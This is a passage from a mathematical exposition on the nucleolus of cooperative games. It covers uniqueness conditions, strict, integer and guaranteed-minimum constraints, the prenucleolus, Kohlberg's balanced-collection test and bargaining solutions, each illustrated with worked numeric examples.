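The proof uses linearity to express θ(z) as a mixture of a and b. The lemma also holds for convex complaints, since a convex function's value at a mixture is at most the mixture of its values. Potters and Tijs (1992), in *The Nucleolus of a Matrix Game and Other Nucleoli*, define the nucleolus for any continuous convex map on a compact convex set. In this setting, Maschler and colleagues prove that every complaint is constant across the nucleolus. Concluding that the nucleolus is a single point also requires that the complaints determine the payoffs.

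If the damage function is not convex, the first half can fail. Suppose planners may put an airport anywhere along a straight 10-kilometre road with a town at its midpoint, and the damage to the town is 5 minus its distance from the airport in kilometres. The damage is continuous and the set of sites is convex, but the damage is zero at both ends of the road and greatest halfway between them.

For coalitional games, though, uniqueness does not require complaints to be linear in the payoffs. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) describes a model by Charnes and Granot in which each coalition's worth is random. A coalition's complaint is the probability that its worth exceeds the amount promised to it. This probability is generally neither linear nor convex in the payoffs, but a theorem still establishes uniqueness when the distribution function of each coalition's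 worth is strictly increasing, so that promising a coalition more always lowers its complaint.

A second version of the midpoint proof, which follows individual coalitions, shows why this is enough. Iñarra and colleagues use it for ordinary excesses, as does *Cooperative Games*. When the coalitions are listed by their excesses at x, the first one whose excess is different at y must have a lower excess there, since otherwise θ(y) would be larger than θ(x). At the midpoint, the coalitions before it keep their excesses, its own excess falls, and no later coalition takes its place. The argument requires only that when a coalition's complaints at x and y differ, its complaint at the midpoint lies strictly between them. This is true whenever a coalition's complaint falls as it receives more money.

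As written, both proofs overlook ties. In the 6-unit game, four coalitions have an excess of 0 at x = (6, 0, 0). If {2} is listed first, its excess falls from 0 to −6 at y = (0, 6, 0), but the largest excess at the midpoint of x and y is still 0 because of {1, 2}. Listing coalitions that tie at x in order of their excesses at y, largest first, fixes the proofs. Then {1, 2} and {3} come before {2}, and the third entry is the first to fall.

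### Why enough coalitions must count

The uniqueness proof ends by comparing the excesses of single players. It would fail if those excesses were not counted and the excesses of the remaining coalitions did not determine each player's payoff. Maschler and colleagues consider games in which some coalitions cannot form, for instance because their members do not speak to each other or an antitrust law forbids it.

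Suppose we compare divisions in the 6-unit game using only the excesses of {1, 2} and {3}. Both excesses are 0 throughout the least core, which is the segment from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0), so every division on that segment belongs to the nucleolus.

The division is still unique when only some coalitions may complain, provided that their total payoffs, together with v(N), determine each player's payoff. In a three-player game, the pairs alone suffice, since player 1's payoff is half of x(12) + x(13) − x(23). The uniqueness theorem that Grabisch and Lorenzini report includes a condition of this kind. If each coalition is written as a list of ones and zeros that marks its members, n of these lists must be linearly independent, so that the coalition totals fix all n payoffs.

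When payoffs are unbounded, the nucleolus may also fail to exist if some coalitions are left out. Suppose only {1} may complain in the 42-unit game and X contains all preimputations. The only excess is then −x₁, which has no minimum because player 1's payoff can rise without limit while the combined payoff of players 2 and 3 falls by the same amount. If {2, 3} may complain as well, the excesses are −x₁ and x₁ − 2, and the larger of the two is lowest at x₁ = 1. The nucleolus now exists, but it is a whole line because neither excess depends on how players 2 and 3 split the other 41 units.

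If X is bounded, as the set of imputations is, leaving out coalitions can produce several tied solutions, but it cannot leave the problem without a solution. For example, if {1} is the only coalition allowed to complain, the solution over the set of imputations is (42, 0, 0).

### Strict, whole-number and contradictory constraints

Suppose two players divide 1 unit, each can get 0 alone, and player 1 must receive strictly less than half. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* uses this example to show that a strict inequality can leave a game without a nucleolus. Player 1 always has the larger excess, −x₁. This excess is −0.4 at (0.4, 0.6) and −0.49 at (0.49, 0.51), and moving x₁ halfway to 0.5 always lowers it further. It would be smallest at the equal split, which the constraint excludes.

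Some strict constraints still leave a nucleolus. If player 1 must receive less than 0.6, for example, the equal split remains available and is the nucleolus. The mixture lemma gives a general rule for strict linear constraints that at least one preimputation satisfies. Replacing "less than" with "at most" enlarges the set of permitted divisions. If the nucleolus of the enlarged set satisfies the original strict constraints, it is also the nucleolus of the original set. If it does not, the original set has no nucleolus, because moving part of the way from any permitted division towards the excluded point stays within the strict constraints and lowers the excess vector.

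A contract term of "less than half" therefore needs a more exact limit. With "at most 49 per cent" the nucleolus is (0.49, 0.51), and with "at most 49.9 per cent" it is (0.499, 0.501). The parties have to choose the limit themselves, because the nucleolus does not determine it.

Whole-number constraints can leave more than one division in the nucleolus. If the 1 unit is indivisible, the only imputations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both belong to the nucleolus because they have the same excess vector, (0, −1). Their midpoint would be better, but it would require splitting the unit. The players could toss a coin, which gives each of them half a unit on average, but this changes the problem from dividing payoffs to dividing chances.

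Ties like this can occur without a single large object. If the 6-unit game had only 5 units, all indivisible, (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) would tie. Integer constraints don't always destroy uniqueness, though. With 6 indivisible units, the nucleolus is still (3, 3, 0), because the best division is already in whole numbers.

Integer variables can also express either-or conditions on divisible money. Suppose the two players sharing 1 unit agree that player 1 receives either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. An auxiliary variable that must be 0 or 1 can select which limit applies. The feasible divisions form two separate segments, and (0.4, 0.6) ties with (0.6, 0.4). *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* proves that integer constraints can single out any finite set of imputations. With n + 1 players, just 2n + 1 inequalities can leave 2ⁿ isolated imputations.

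Finally, the constraints may contradict one another, which leaves X empty. In an example from the same work, a group sells a service for 100 euros, and each member must receive at least the cost of the tasks that member performs. No division meets this requirement if even the cheapest way of assigning the tasks costs more than the group has left after paying for communication.

A contradiction among linear constraints always has a simple proof. One can multiply some of the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them, together with a multiple of the equation for the total, to get an impossible statement. For example, guaranteeing each player in the 42-unit game at least 20 gives 42 ≥ 60. A computer detects this in the first linear program, before using the excesses.

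### Which linear constraints keep the answer unique

Non-strict linear inequalities over real numbers keep the feasible set closed and convex. If they are consistent with one another and with the fixed total, there is exactly one nucleolus, however many inequalities there are and even if the set is unbounded. The same is true when the inequalities include auxiliary variables, as long as those variables also range over the real numbers and the list of inequalities is finite.

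Similar-looking agreements can therefore differ in whether they leave a single nucleolus. In the 6-unit game, a rule that the payoffs of players 1 and 2 may differ by at most 2 amounts to two linear inequalities, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 2, so the feasible set stays convex, and the nucleolus is (3, 3, 0). A rule that they must differ by at least 2 splits the feasible set into two pieces, and (4, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) tie for the nucleolus.

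## Individual rationality as the first constraint

The usual definition of the nucleolus already includes a linear constraint for each player. It chooses among imputations, so each player i's payoff must satisfy xᵢ ≥ v(i), a requirement called individual rationality. Without this requirement, the feasible payoffs are all the preimputations, and the nucleolus over them is called the prenucleolus. The nucleolus and prenucleolus coincide in the 42-unit game and the 6-unit game, but in some games individual rationality changes every payoff.

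### A player who would have to pay

Suppose three players together earn v(N) = 3, while the pairs would earn v(12) = 8, v(13) = 4 and v(23) = 3, and each player alone would earn 0. At any preimputation x, the excess of {1, 2} is 5 + x₃, that of {1, 3} is 1 + x₂, and that of {2, 3} is x₁. These excesses add up to 9, so the largest is at least 3. It equals 3 only at (3, 2, −2), which is therefore the prenucleolus and requires player 3 to pay the others 2 units.

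If payoffs must be non-negative, the excess of {1, 2} is at least 5, and it equals 5 only if x₃ = 0. Players 1 and 2 then share the 3 units, and the next largest excess is the larger of 1 + x₂ and x₁. This is smallest when 1 + x₂ = x₁, so the nucleolus is (2, 1, 0).

| Coalition | Worth | Excess at (3, 2, −2) | Excess at (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
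| {3} | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| {1} | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Only player 3's payoff violated individual rationality, but all three payoffs change because the 2 units added to it must come from players 1 and 2. If player 1 gives up a units and player 2 gives up 2 − a, the excesses of {1, 3} and {2, 3} become 1 + a and 3 − a. The larger of these is smallest at a = 1, so players 1 and 2 lose one unit each.

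The prenucleolus takes player 3's complaint into account, but larger complaints have priority. At (3, 2, −2), the coalition {3} has an excess of 2, while the pairs have an excess of 3. Maschler and colleagues point out that a single player's worth normally measures that player's complaint, as any coalition's worth does, and also limits which divisions are allowed. The prenucleolus uses it only to measure the complaint.

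Whether a negative payoff is acceptable depends on whether player 3 can refuse to take part. If a law obliges all three to join a common scheme, charging player 3 is defensible, since players 1 and 2 would earn 5 more without this player. If participation is voluntary, player 3 would refuse to pay. Players 1 and 2 would then have an even stronger reason to leave, because individual rationality doesn't guarantee them as a pair what they could earn together without player 3.

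Iñarra and colleagues regard the versions without individual rationality as "the true solution concepts", and Sobolev's 1975 axioms characterize the prenucleolus rather than the nucleolus. In many economic applications, the choice between the two makes no difference.

### When the constraint has no effect

If the prenucleolus is an imputation, it is also the nucleolus, because no preimputation, and hence no imputation, has a smaller excess vector. When the core is non-empty, the prenucleolus lies in it, by the same argument as for the nucleolus. Every core point is an imputation, so in this case the prenucleolus is always the nucleolus.

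It is also the case in every superadditive game, even if the core is empty. To prove this, suppose that the prenucleolus x gives some player i less than v(i). The excess of {i} is then positive, so the largest excess at x is positive too. Every coalition with the largest excess must contain i. Otherwise, let S be such a coalition without i. By superadditivity,

e(S ∪ {i}, x) ≥ e(S, x) + e({i}, x) > e(S, x).

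If S ∪ {i} is not the whole group, this contradicts the choice of S. If it is the whole group, its excess is 0, so the excess of S is negative, which is also a contradiction. (Iñarra and colleagues, whose proof this is, pass over the second case.)

The other players can each give i the same small amount. Each coalition with the largest excess at x contains i but lacks at least one of the other players, so its total rises and its excess falls. If the amount is small enough, no other coalition's excess will exceed theirs. The largest excess is then lower than at x, so x is not the prenucleolus.

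The proof applies superadditivity only to mergers between a coalition and a single player. Games that satisfy v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v(i) for every such merger are called zero-monotonic. A result in *The Positive Prekernel of a Cooperative Game* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 2000) also implies that the prenucleolus is individually rational in these games. For example, suppose that among four players, {1, 2} and {3, 4} each earn 5, every group of three also earns 5, all four earn 6, and the remaining coalitions earn 0. The game is not superadditive, since the two productive pairs earn 10 in total separately but only 6 together. It is zero-monotonic, however, because single players earn 0 and adding one never lowers a coalition's worth. Its prenucleolus is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which gives each player more than the 0 they would earn alone.

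Even zero-monotonicity is not necessary for the prenucleolus to be individually rational. If the players in the 42-unit game earn only 35 together, the game is not zero-monotonic, but the prenucleolus still gives player 1 about 1.67, player 2 about 11.67 and player 3 about 21.67. In a game like this, one has to find the prenucleolus or test a candidate for it to know whether the constraint matters.

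### Balanced collections

Elon Kohlberg published such a test in 1971. It relies on balanced collections of coalitions, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley had introduced to determine when a game has a non-empty core. A collection is balanced if we can give each coalition S in it a positive weight λ(S) so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. We can think of the weights as working time. Each player has one day, and a coalition with weight ½ occupies all its members for half a day.

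The coalitions {1, 2} and {3} form a balanced collection with weights of 1, as does any partition of the players. The three pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are balanced with weights of ½. But {1, 2} and {1, 3} alone are not balanced. Player 2 belongs only to {1, 2} and player 3 only to {1, 3}, so both coalitions must have weight 1, and the weights of player 1's coalitions would then sum to 2 instead of 1.

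*Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) describes the same condition geometrically. Each coalition, written as a list of ones and zeros, is a corner of a cube. A collection is balanced when some average of its corners, with every corner given positive weight, lies on the cube's main diagonal away from the origin. The three pairs are the corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and they are balanced because the centre of the triangle between them, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), is on the diagonal. The first two pairs alone are not balanced, since the segment between their corners never meets the diagonal.

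For the nucleolus, the important property is that no transfer between players changes the weighted sum of the excesses in a balanced collection. Multiplying each excess by its weight and adding gives

Σ λ(S) e(S, x) = Σ λ(S) v(S) − v(N),

because the weights count each player's payoff exactly once. The right-hand side doesn't depend on x. If a transfer lowers one excess in the collection, it must therefore raise another.

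This equation also gives a condition for the core. At a core point no excess is positive, so Σ λ(S) v(S) can be at most v(N) for any balanced collection. The earlier proof that the 42-unit game has an empty core is an example, with weights of ½ for the three pairs. Bondareva and Shapley proved the converse, that the core is non-empty if every balanced collection satisfies the inequality. Only the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection, need to be checked, but large games have far too many to list. Bludov and Zuev show that for n players their number grows like 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!. For ten players, this expression is about 7 × 10²⁰.

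### Kohlberg's test

Kohlberg's test needs no such list, because the division itself determines which collections to check. For any threshold t, let D(t) be the set of coalitions, other than N and the empty coalition, whose excess at x is at least t. A preimputation x is the prenucleolus exactly when D(t) is balanced for every t at which it is non-empty. (Dornai and Pintér (2024), in *TU-games with utilities*, state the theorem in this form. Kohlberg's original version was for the nucleolus and includes the individual floors discussed below.)

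At the equal split in the 42-unit game, the threshold t = 12 selects only {2, 3}. This collection is not balanced because it leaves out player 1, and moving money from player 1 to players 2 and 3 would reduce the largest excess. At (4, 14, 24), the highest threshold, t = 2, selects all three pairs, which form a balanced collection.

The division (4, 2, 0) in the 6-unit game passes the test at t = 0 but fails it at t = −2. At t = 0, the test selects {1, 2} and {3}, which are balanced. At t = −2, it adds {2} and {2, 3}. Player 1 belongs only to {1, 2}, so that coalition must have weight 1, which leaves no weight for {2} and {2, 3}. A transfer from player 1 to player 2 improves the division because it lowers the excesses of {2} and {2, 3} and leaves those of {1, 2} and {3} unchanged.

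It follows, as Iñarra and colleagues note, that at the prenucleolus each player belongs to at least one of the coalitions with the largest excess and is outside at least one other. Otherwise, a transfer to or from that player would lower the excess of all these coalitions. The point (2, 1, 0) in the game above fails this quick check because only {1, 2} has the largest excess, so it cannot be the prenucleolus.

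**Why the test works.** A transfer is a list of changes y whose entries add up to 0. The test rests on the following equivalence: a collection D is balanced exactly when no transfer lowers the excess of some coalition in D without raising the excess of another. The equation for the weighted sum proves one direction, since a balanced collection never allows such a transfer. The other direction follows from linear duality. In Nguyen (2016), in *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus*, the proof uses the following program for each coalition C in D:

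maximise λ(C)

subject to: the weights of the coalitions in D containing player i add up to α, for every player i, and no weight is negative.

The number α is free and the same for all players. Setting every variable to 0 satisfies the constraints, and doubling a solution gives another solution, so the maximum is either 0 or infinite. A feasible solution to the dual program is a transfer y that gives C at least 1 more unit and no coalition in D any less. By duality, the maximum is infinite exactly when no such transfer exists.

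So if no transfer helps C without hurting another coalition in D, some solution has λ(C) positive. Then α is positive too, and dividing all the weights by α makes each player's total 1. Doing this for every coalition in D and averaging the results gives all positive weights, so D is balanced.

Now suppose that D(t) is not balanced for some t. Then some transfer lowers at least one excess in D(t) and raises none of the others in D(t). It may raise excesses outside D(t), but these start below t, and they stay below all the excesses in D(t) if the transfer is small enough. The excess vector therefore becomes lexicographically smaller, so x is not the prenucleolus.

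Conversely, suppose that D(t) is balanced at every threshold, and let z be the prenucleolus. Moving from x to z cannot raise any of the largest excesses, because that would give z the larger excess vector. Since the coalitions with the largest excess are balanced, their excesses cannot fall either, so they are the same at x and z. The same argument applies at each lower threshold in turn. Every single-player coalition therefore has the same excess at both points, so x = z.

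The proof uses only the direction in which each complaint changes, so Dornai and Pintér extend the test to complaints measured on other scales, such as the excess per member. Changing the scale changes which coalitions reach a threshold but not the definition of balance. At (3, 2, −2), for example, the complaint per member is 2 for {3} and 1.5 for each pair. Only {3} reaches the highest threshold, so this point is not the prenucleolus for complaints per member.

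The test may have to check almost as many thresholds as there are coalitions, and Nguyen describes the original version as almost impossible in general with more than 25 players. Once a collection of coalitions has passed, no transfer still under consideration can change the total of any coalition in it. This also fixes the total of every coalition whose list of ones and zeros is a linear combination of their lists and N's. Later rounds can skip all of these coalitions, so at most n − 1 rounds are necessary, as with the sequence of linear programs. At (3, 2, −2), one round is enough because the totals of the three pairs determine every payoff.

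Meinhardt disputed Nguyen's proof in 2017. Nguyen acknowledged slips in the handling of players at their floors but defended the method. The shortcut appears sound, because the skipped coalitions are exactly those whose excesses no remaining transfer can change. The shortcut reduces the number of rounds but does not make it easier to find the worst remaining coalition in each round.

### What changes when a floor is tight

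Individual rationality rules out some transfers. A player i who receives more than v(i) can still give up a little, but one who receives exactly v(i) cannot give up anything, so any permitted transfer y must satisfy yᵢ ≥ 0 for that player. A division can therefore be the nucleolus even when a forbidden transfer would improve it.

Each additional inequality on the transfer adds a non-negative weight to the dual program. The revised test therefore allows the coalitions {i} with tight floors to help balance D(t). Every coalition in D(t) still needs a positive weight, while these singletons may have any non-negative weight. An imputation x is the nucleolus exactly when such weights exist for every t at which D(t) is non-empty. This is Kohlberg's original version of the test, and the additional weights are why it treats players held at their individual worth separately.

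The helpers' weights may be zero because the condition concerns the excesses in D(t). A transfer may give more to a player at the floor, but it rules out x only if it also lowers an excess in D(t) without raising another.

At (2, 1, 0), only player 3's floor is tight, so {3} may help:

| Threshold | Coalitions in D(t) | Weights in D(t) | Weight of the helper {3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |
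| 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | ½ each | 0 |

Without the helper, the first row would not balance, as shown by the transfer that gives one unit each to players 1 and 2 and takes two from player 3. The floor rules out this transfer, which would lead back to (3, 2, −2). The second row balances without the helper, and the totals of the three pairs determine all the payoffs, so no lower threshold needs checking. Therefore, (2, 1, 0) is the nucleolus.

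The test still rejects other divisions that give player 3 nothing. At (1.5, 1.5, 0), the excesses of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are 5, 2.5 and 1.5. Only {1, 2} and {1, 3} meet the threshold 2.5. Player 2 belongs only to {1, 2}, so that coalition must have weight 1. This uses up player 1's weight and leaves none for {1, 3}. The helper {3} cannot fix this because it does not contain player 1. A transfer from player 2 to player 1 respects the floor and improves the division.

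### Guaranteed minimums for any coalition

Nothing in the duality argument requires a floor to belong to a single player or to equal that player's worth. Maschler and colleagues generalize the test to what they call truncated games. In these games, any coalition U may have a guaranteed minimum a(U), so the feasible payoffs are the preimputations that satisfy

x(U) ≥ a(U)

for every coalition U with a guarantee. The number a(U) need not have anything to do with v(U). Ordinary games with individual rationality are the special case in which each single player i has the guarantee v(i) and larger coalitions have none.

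The paper interprets the guarantees as conditions under which the players will agree to work together at all. Following a suggestion by Aumann, it also compares the feasible set to a core with adjustable tolerances. The core requires every excess to be at most 0, whereas a guarantee requires the excess of U to be at most v(U) − a(U), a bound that can vary by coalition.

Their theorem replaces the single players who receive exactly their minimum with all coalitions that receive exactly their guaranteed minimum. A feasible division x belongs to the nucleolus exactly when, for every threshold t at which D(t) is non-empty, D(t) is balanced with the help of these coalitions. They first prove this for the highest threshold with a pair of dual linear programs. For a lower threshold, they reduce the worths of the coalitions with larger excesses until all the selected coalitions have the same excess.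 This turns the problem into the case they have already proved.

For example, suppose players 1 and 2 in the 42-unit game are guaranteed 24 between them. The original nucleolus (4, 14, 24) gives them only 18. Under the guarantee, x₃ is at most 18. The excesses of {2, 3} and {1, 3} are x₁ − 2 and x₂ − 12, which add up to at least 24 − 14 = 10. The larger excess is therefore at least 5, and it equals 5 only at (7, 17, 18).

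The test confirms that this is the nucleolus. At the threshold 5, D(t) contains {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which are not balanced on their own because player 3 belongs to both. The coalition {1, 2} has an excess of only −4, but it may be added to the collection because it receives exactly its guarantee. Weights of ½ on all three pairs then balance the collection. At the threshold −4, D(t) itself also contains {1, 2}, and the same weights work.

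The weights also provide a short proof that no feasible division has a smaller largest excess. If all excesses are at most ε, then x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for each coalition S in D(t). Multiplying these inequalities and the guarantees by their weights and adding gives, in the example,

42 ≥ ½(30 − ε) + ½(40 − ε) + ½ · 24 = 47 − ε,

so ε is at least 5. Anyone who knows the weights can check this bound without solving a linear program.

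Truncated games may also bar some coalitions from complaining. A barred coalition can still have a guarantee, because its members can refuse to join the others unless they receive enough, even if they cannot form a group of their own. The test then leaves barred coalitions out of D(t) but includes them as helpers if their guarantees are tight.

Dornai (2025) points out in *Characterisation sets for the prenucleolus* that the prenucleolus may be empty or contain several points when only some coalitions count. At the lowest threshold, D(t) contains every permitted coalition, so by the test these coalitions must form a balanced collection if a prenucleolus exists. Dornai and Pintér prove that this condition is also sufficient. They also show that the earlier condition for a single point, that the coalition totals and v(N) determine every payoff, is necessary as well as sufficient.

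In the earlier 42-unit examples, {1} alone is not balanced, so there is no prenucleolus, while {1} and {2, 3} are balanced but leave the split between players 2 and 3 open. With individual rationality, {1} alone is enough to determine the payoffs, which are (42, 0, 0). Players 2 and 3 then receive exactly their minimum payoffs, so {2} and {3} can be used to balance {1}, with weights of 1.

Guarantees can also express ceilings, because limiting a coalition's total to b is the same as guaranteeing the other players a total of at least v(N) − b. They cannot express a cap on the gap between two payoffs, such as x₃ − x₂ ≤ 6, because such a cap does not set a minimum for any coalition's total. Nguyen conjectured that the test extends to any set defined by linear inequalities if one replaces the tight floors with the tight inequalities. The duality argument supports this, since any tight linear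 inequality restricts the permitted transfers in the same way.

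## Ruling out divisions without changing any coalition's complaint

If the prenucleolus already gives every player at least their individual worth, requiring individual rationality changes nothing. More generally, the nucleolus stays the same under any payoff-only constraint it already satisfies. Such a constraint limits the final division without changing any coalition's worth or excess.

To prove this, let x be the nucleolus of X, let Y be the set of points in X that satisfy the new constraints, and suppose that x is in Y. Every point y in Y also belongs to X, so θ(x) is lexicographically no larger than θ(y). The constraints do not change any excess, so x still has the lexicographically smallest excess vector in Y. Any other point of Y that tied with x would also tie with it in X, so if the nucleolus of X is a single point, the nucleolus of Y is too.

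The proof does not require the constraints to be linear or Y to be convex, so it also covers whole-number payoffs and either-or conditions.

In the 42-unit game, the cap x₁ ≤ 10 removes about 58 per cent of the triangle of imputations. The nucleolus, (4, 14, 24), does not move because it gives player 1 only 4. One can check this by substituting the old payoffs into the new inequality, without solving a linear program.

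### A stronger version for sets

Maschler and colleagues call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. They state it for rules that may select several points. The basic form applies only if every selected point satisfies the new constraints, while their stronger version requires at least one to do so. If Y contains at least one point of the nucleolus of X, the nucleolus of Y consists of the points of the nucleolus of X that lie in Y. This is because the smallest excess vector is then the same for both sets, and the points of Y that attain it are those that attained it in X.

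For example, suppose again that only {1, 2} and {3} may complain in the 6-unit game, so that the nucleolus is the segment from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0). The cap x₁ ≤ 4 cuts off one end of the segment. The basic version doesn't apply, but the stronger one implies that the new nucleolus is the rest of the segment, from (4, 2, 0) to (0, 6, 0).

In a third version, the players agree on something other than payoffs. Suppose they negotiate a tariff with a fixed charge and a charge per unit, and each tariff leads to a division that varies continuously with the two charges. If at least one available tariff leads to the nucleolus, the best tariffs are exactly those that lead to it. Several tariffs may lead to it, because a higher fixed charge can offset a lower charge per unit.

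### When the old nucleolus is no longer allowed

Suppose the old nucleolus x violates some of the new constraints. Assume also that X is convex, that the constraints are finitely many non-strict linear inequalities, and that some point of X satisfies all of them. Then at least one constraint that x violates holds with equality at the new nucleolus z.

To see why, suppose instead that z satisfied all of these constraints with room to spare. Take a small step from z towards x, to the point

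w = (1 − t)z + tx,

where t is a small positive number. This point satisfies every constraint that both z and x satisfy. If t is small enough, it also satisfies the constraints that x violates, because z has room to spare in each of them. So w is a permitted division. But by the mixture lemma, any step towards the nucleolus of X lowers the excess vector, so w would be better than z, which is impossible.

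If x violates only one constraint, we can therefore replace that inequality with an equation, which leaves one fewer payoff to work out. If x violates several constraints, some of them may hold with strict inequality at the new nucleolus. For example, the floor x₁ ≥ 6 and the cap x₃ ≤ 23.5 both exclude (4, 14, 24). With the floor alone, the nucleolus is (6, 13, 23), as shown below. This point satisfies the cap, so by independence, adding the cap doesn't change the nucleolus.

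Conversely, a constraint that has no effect alone can matter in combination with others, so one cannot discard a constraint merely because the original nucleolus satisfies it. The original nucleolus satisfies x₂ ≤ 15, so this cap alone changes nothing. The cap x₃ ≤ 20 moves the nucleolus to (6, 16, 20), which violates x₂ ≤ 15. Under both caps, player 1 must receive at least 7, and the nucleolus is (7, 15, 20).

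Dropping a linear constraint that is slack at the nucleolus doesn't change the nucleolus. If it did, the new nucleolus would have to violate the constraint, since otherwise independence would make it the nucleolus of the constrained problem too. But then the constraint would have held with equality at the original nucleolus, contradicting the assumption that it was slack there.

The result about equality does need convexity. If the 42 units are indivisible and player 1 must receive at least 4.5, player 1 receives 5 rather than 4.5, because any move back towards 4 must be a whole unit.

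### Who pays for a floor or a cap

At any preimputation of the 42-unit game, the excesses of {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} are x₁ − 2, x₂ − 12 and x₃ − 22. The old nucleolus gives player 1 4 units, so under the floor x₁ ≥ 6 player 1 receives exactly 6. The excess of {2, 3} is then 4. Players 2 and 3 share the other 36 units, so the excesses of {1, 3} and {1, 2} add up to 2. The larger of these two excesses is smallest when both are 1, which gives (6, 13, 23).

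Under the cap x₃ ≤ 20, player 3 receives exactly 20 and the others share 22. The excesses of {2, 3} and {1, 3} then add up to 8, so the larger of them is smallest when both are 4, which gives (6, 16, 20).

The constraint x₃ − x₂ ≤ 6, whose boundary is the vertical line in the drawing of the triangle, works the same way. On that line, x₃ = x₂ + 6 and x₁ = 36 − 2x₂, so the excesses of {2, 3} and {1, 3} are 34 − 2x₂ and x₂ − 12, which are equal at x₂ = 15⅓.

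| Constraint | Nucleolus | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or x₁ ≤ 10 | (4, 14, 24) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ ≥ 6 | (6, 13, 23) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| x₃ ≤ 20 | (6, 16, 20) | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| x₃ − x₂ ≤ 6 | (5⅓, 15⅓, 21⅓) | −⅔ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

Players 2 and 3 each give up one unit to meet player 1's floor, although player 3 has far more. Taking both units from player 3 would leave {1, 3} with an excess of 2 and {1, 2} with an excess of 0, instead of 1 each. The players' wealth matters only through its effect on the coalitions' complaints.

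Under the limit on the gap between players 2 and 3, player 3 gives up 2⅔ units, and players 1 and 2 gain equally. If player 2 received all 2⅔ units, the excess of {1, 3} would rise to 4⅔ while that of {2, 3} stayed at 2. A regulator who adopts such a limit to help player 2 should expect half the money to go to player 1.

Who pays for a floor can also depend on how high it is. As player 1's floor rises to 20, players 2 and 3 continue to pay equally, and the nucleolus reaches (20, 6, 16). As the floor rises from 20 to 30, player 3 pays for the whole increase, and the nucleolus reaches (30, 6, 6). Player 2's payoff stays at 6 in this range because {2} and {1, 3} both have an excess of −6. Taking money from player 2 would raise the excess of {2}, and giving player 2 money would raise the excess of {1, 3}. Above 30, players 2 and 3 pay equally again.

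**Checking a result.** Kohlberg's test, in the form for guaranteed minimums, confirms (6, 13, 23). The coalition {1} receives exactly its minimum there, so it may help to balance the others:

| Threshold | Coalitions in D(t) | Weights in D(t) | Weight of the helper {1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {2, 3} | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | ½ each | 0 |

The three pairs determine every payoff, so no lower threshold needs checking. The weights in the first row also give a lower bound on the largest excess under the floor. If no excess is above ε, then 42 ≥ (40 − ε) + 6, so ε is at least 4. Raising the floor by one unit raises this bound by one unit.

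The cap on player 3 amounts to guaranteeing players 1 and 2 a total of 22. In the earlier calculation, a guarantee of 24 gave a lower bound of 5 on ε, and a guarantee of 22 gives a bound of 4. Lowering the cap by one unit raises the bound by only half a unit, because players 1 and 2 share that unit and the complaints of {2, 3} and {1, 3} rise together.

### A joint floor

*Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* gives an example where four players share 10 units, and players 3 and 4 together demand at least half. Suppose that all smaller coalitions are worth 0 and that the demand restricts only the final division. Each smaller coalition's excess is then minus the amount it receives, so the largest excess is minus the lowest payoff. Without the demand, the nucleolus is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which already gives players 3 and 4 a total of 5, so the demand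 does not change it.

If players 3 and 4 demand 6, the old nucleolus violates the constraint, so they receive exactly 6. Players 1 and 2 share the remaining 4 units, so the lowest payoff is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if they split the 4 units equally. Raising the lower of the payoffs of players 3 and 4 as far as possible then gives (2, 2, 3, 3).

Under the nucleolus, a guarantee has no effect unless the players who hold it would otherwise receive less. Players 3 and 4 might object that their guarantee of 5 ought to be worth something to them. One could pay them the 5 units first and then divide the rest equally among all four, which would give (1.25, 1.25, 3.75, 3.75). But this rule violates independence, since the equal split was still available.

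### Should losing options weaken a claim?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives became prominent through John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950. In it, two people must agree on one point from a set of possible utility pairs, and if they fail, both get 0. Nash's solution is the pair with the largest product of utilities. Independence is the most disputed of the axioms he derived it from.

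Suppose the possible agreements form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 100). Nash's solution is (5, 50). If a new rule removes every agreement that gives player 2 more than 50, the solution is still (5, 50). *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* uses a cut with these numbers to restate an objection in the tradition of Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. The objection is that player 2 could have received up to 100 before the cut, twice the new limit, and so had grounds to claim more then than afterward. The economist William Thomson made the same point about cuts that hurt one side, asking "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" (quoted in Nakada and Nakamura's *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, 2025).

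Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used four axioms to derive a different solution. They replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires roughly that a player not lose when the set of agreements expands in that player's favour. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) constructs the solution by drawing a line from the disagreement point towards the point that combines both players' best possible payoffs. The solution is where this line leaves the set of agreements. In the triangle above, it is also (5, 50). After the cut, the best payoffs are 10 and 50, and the solution moves to (6⅔, 33⅓), so player 2 loses a third of the original payoff.

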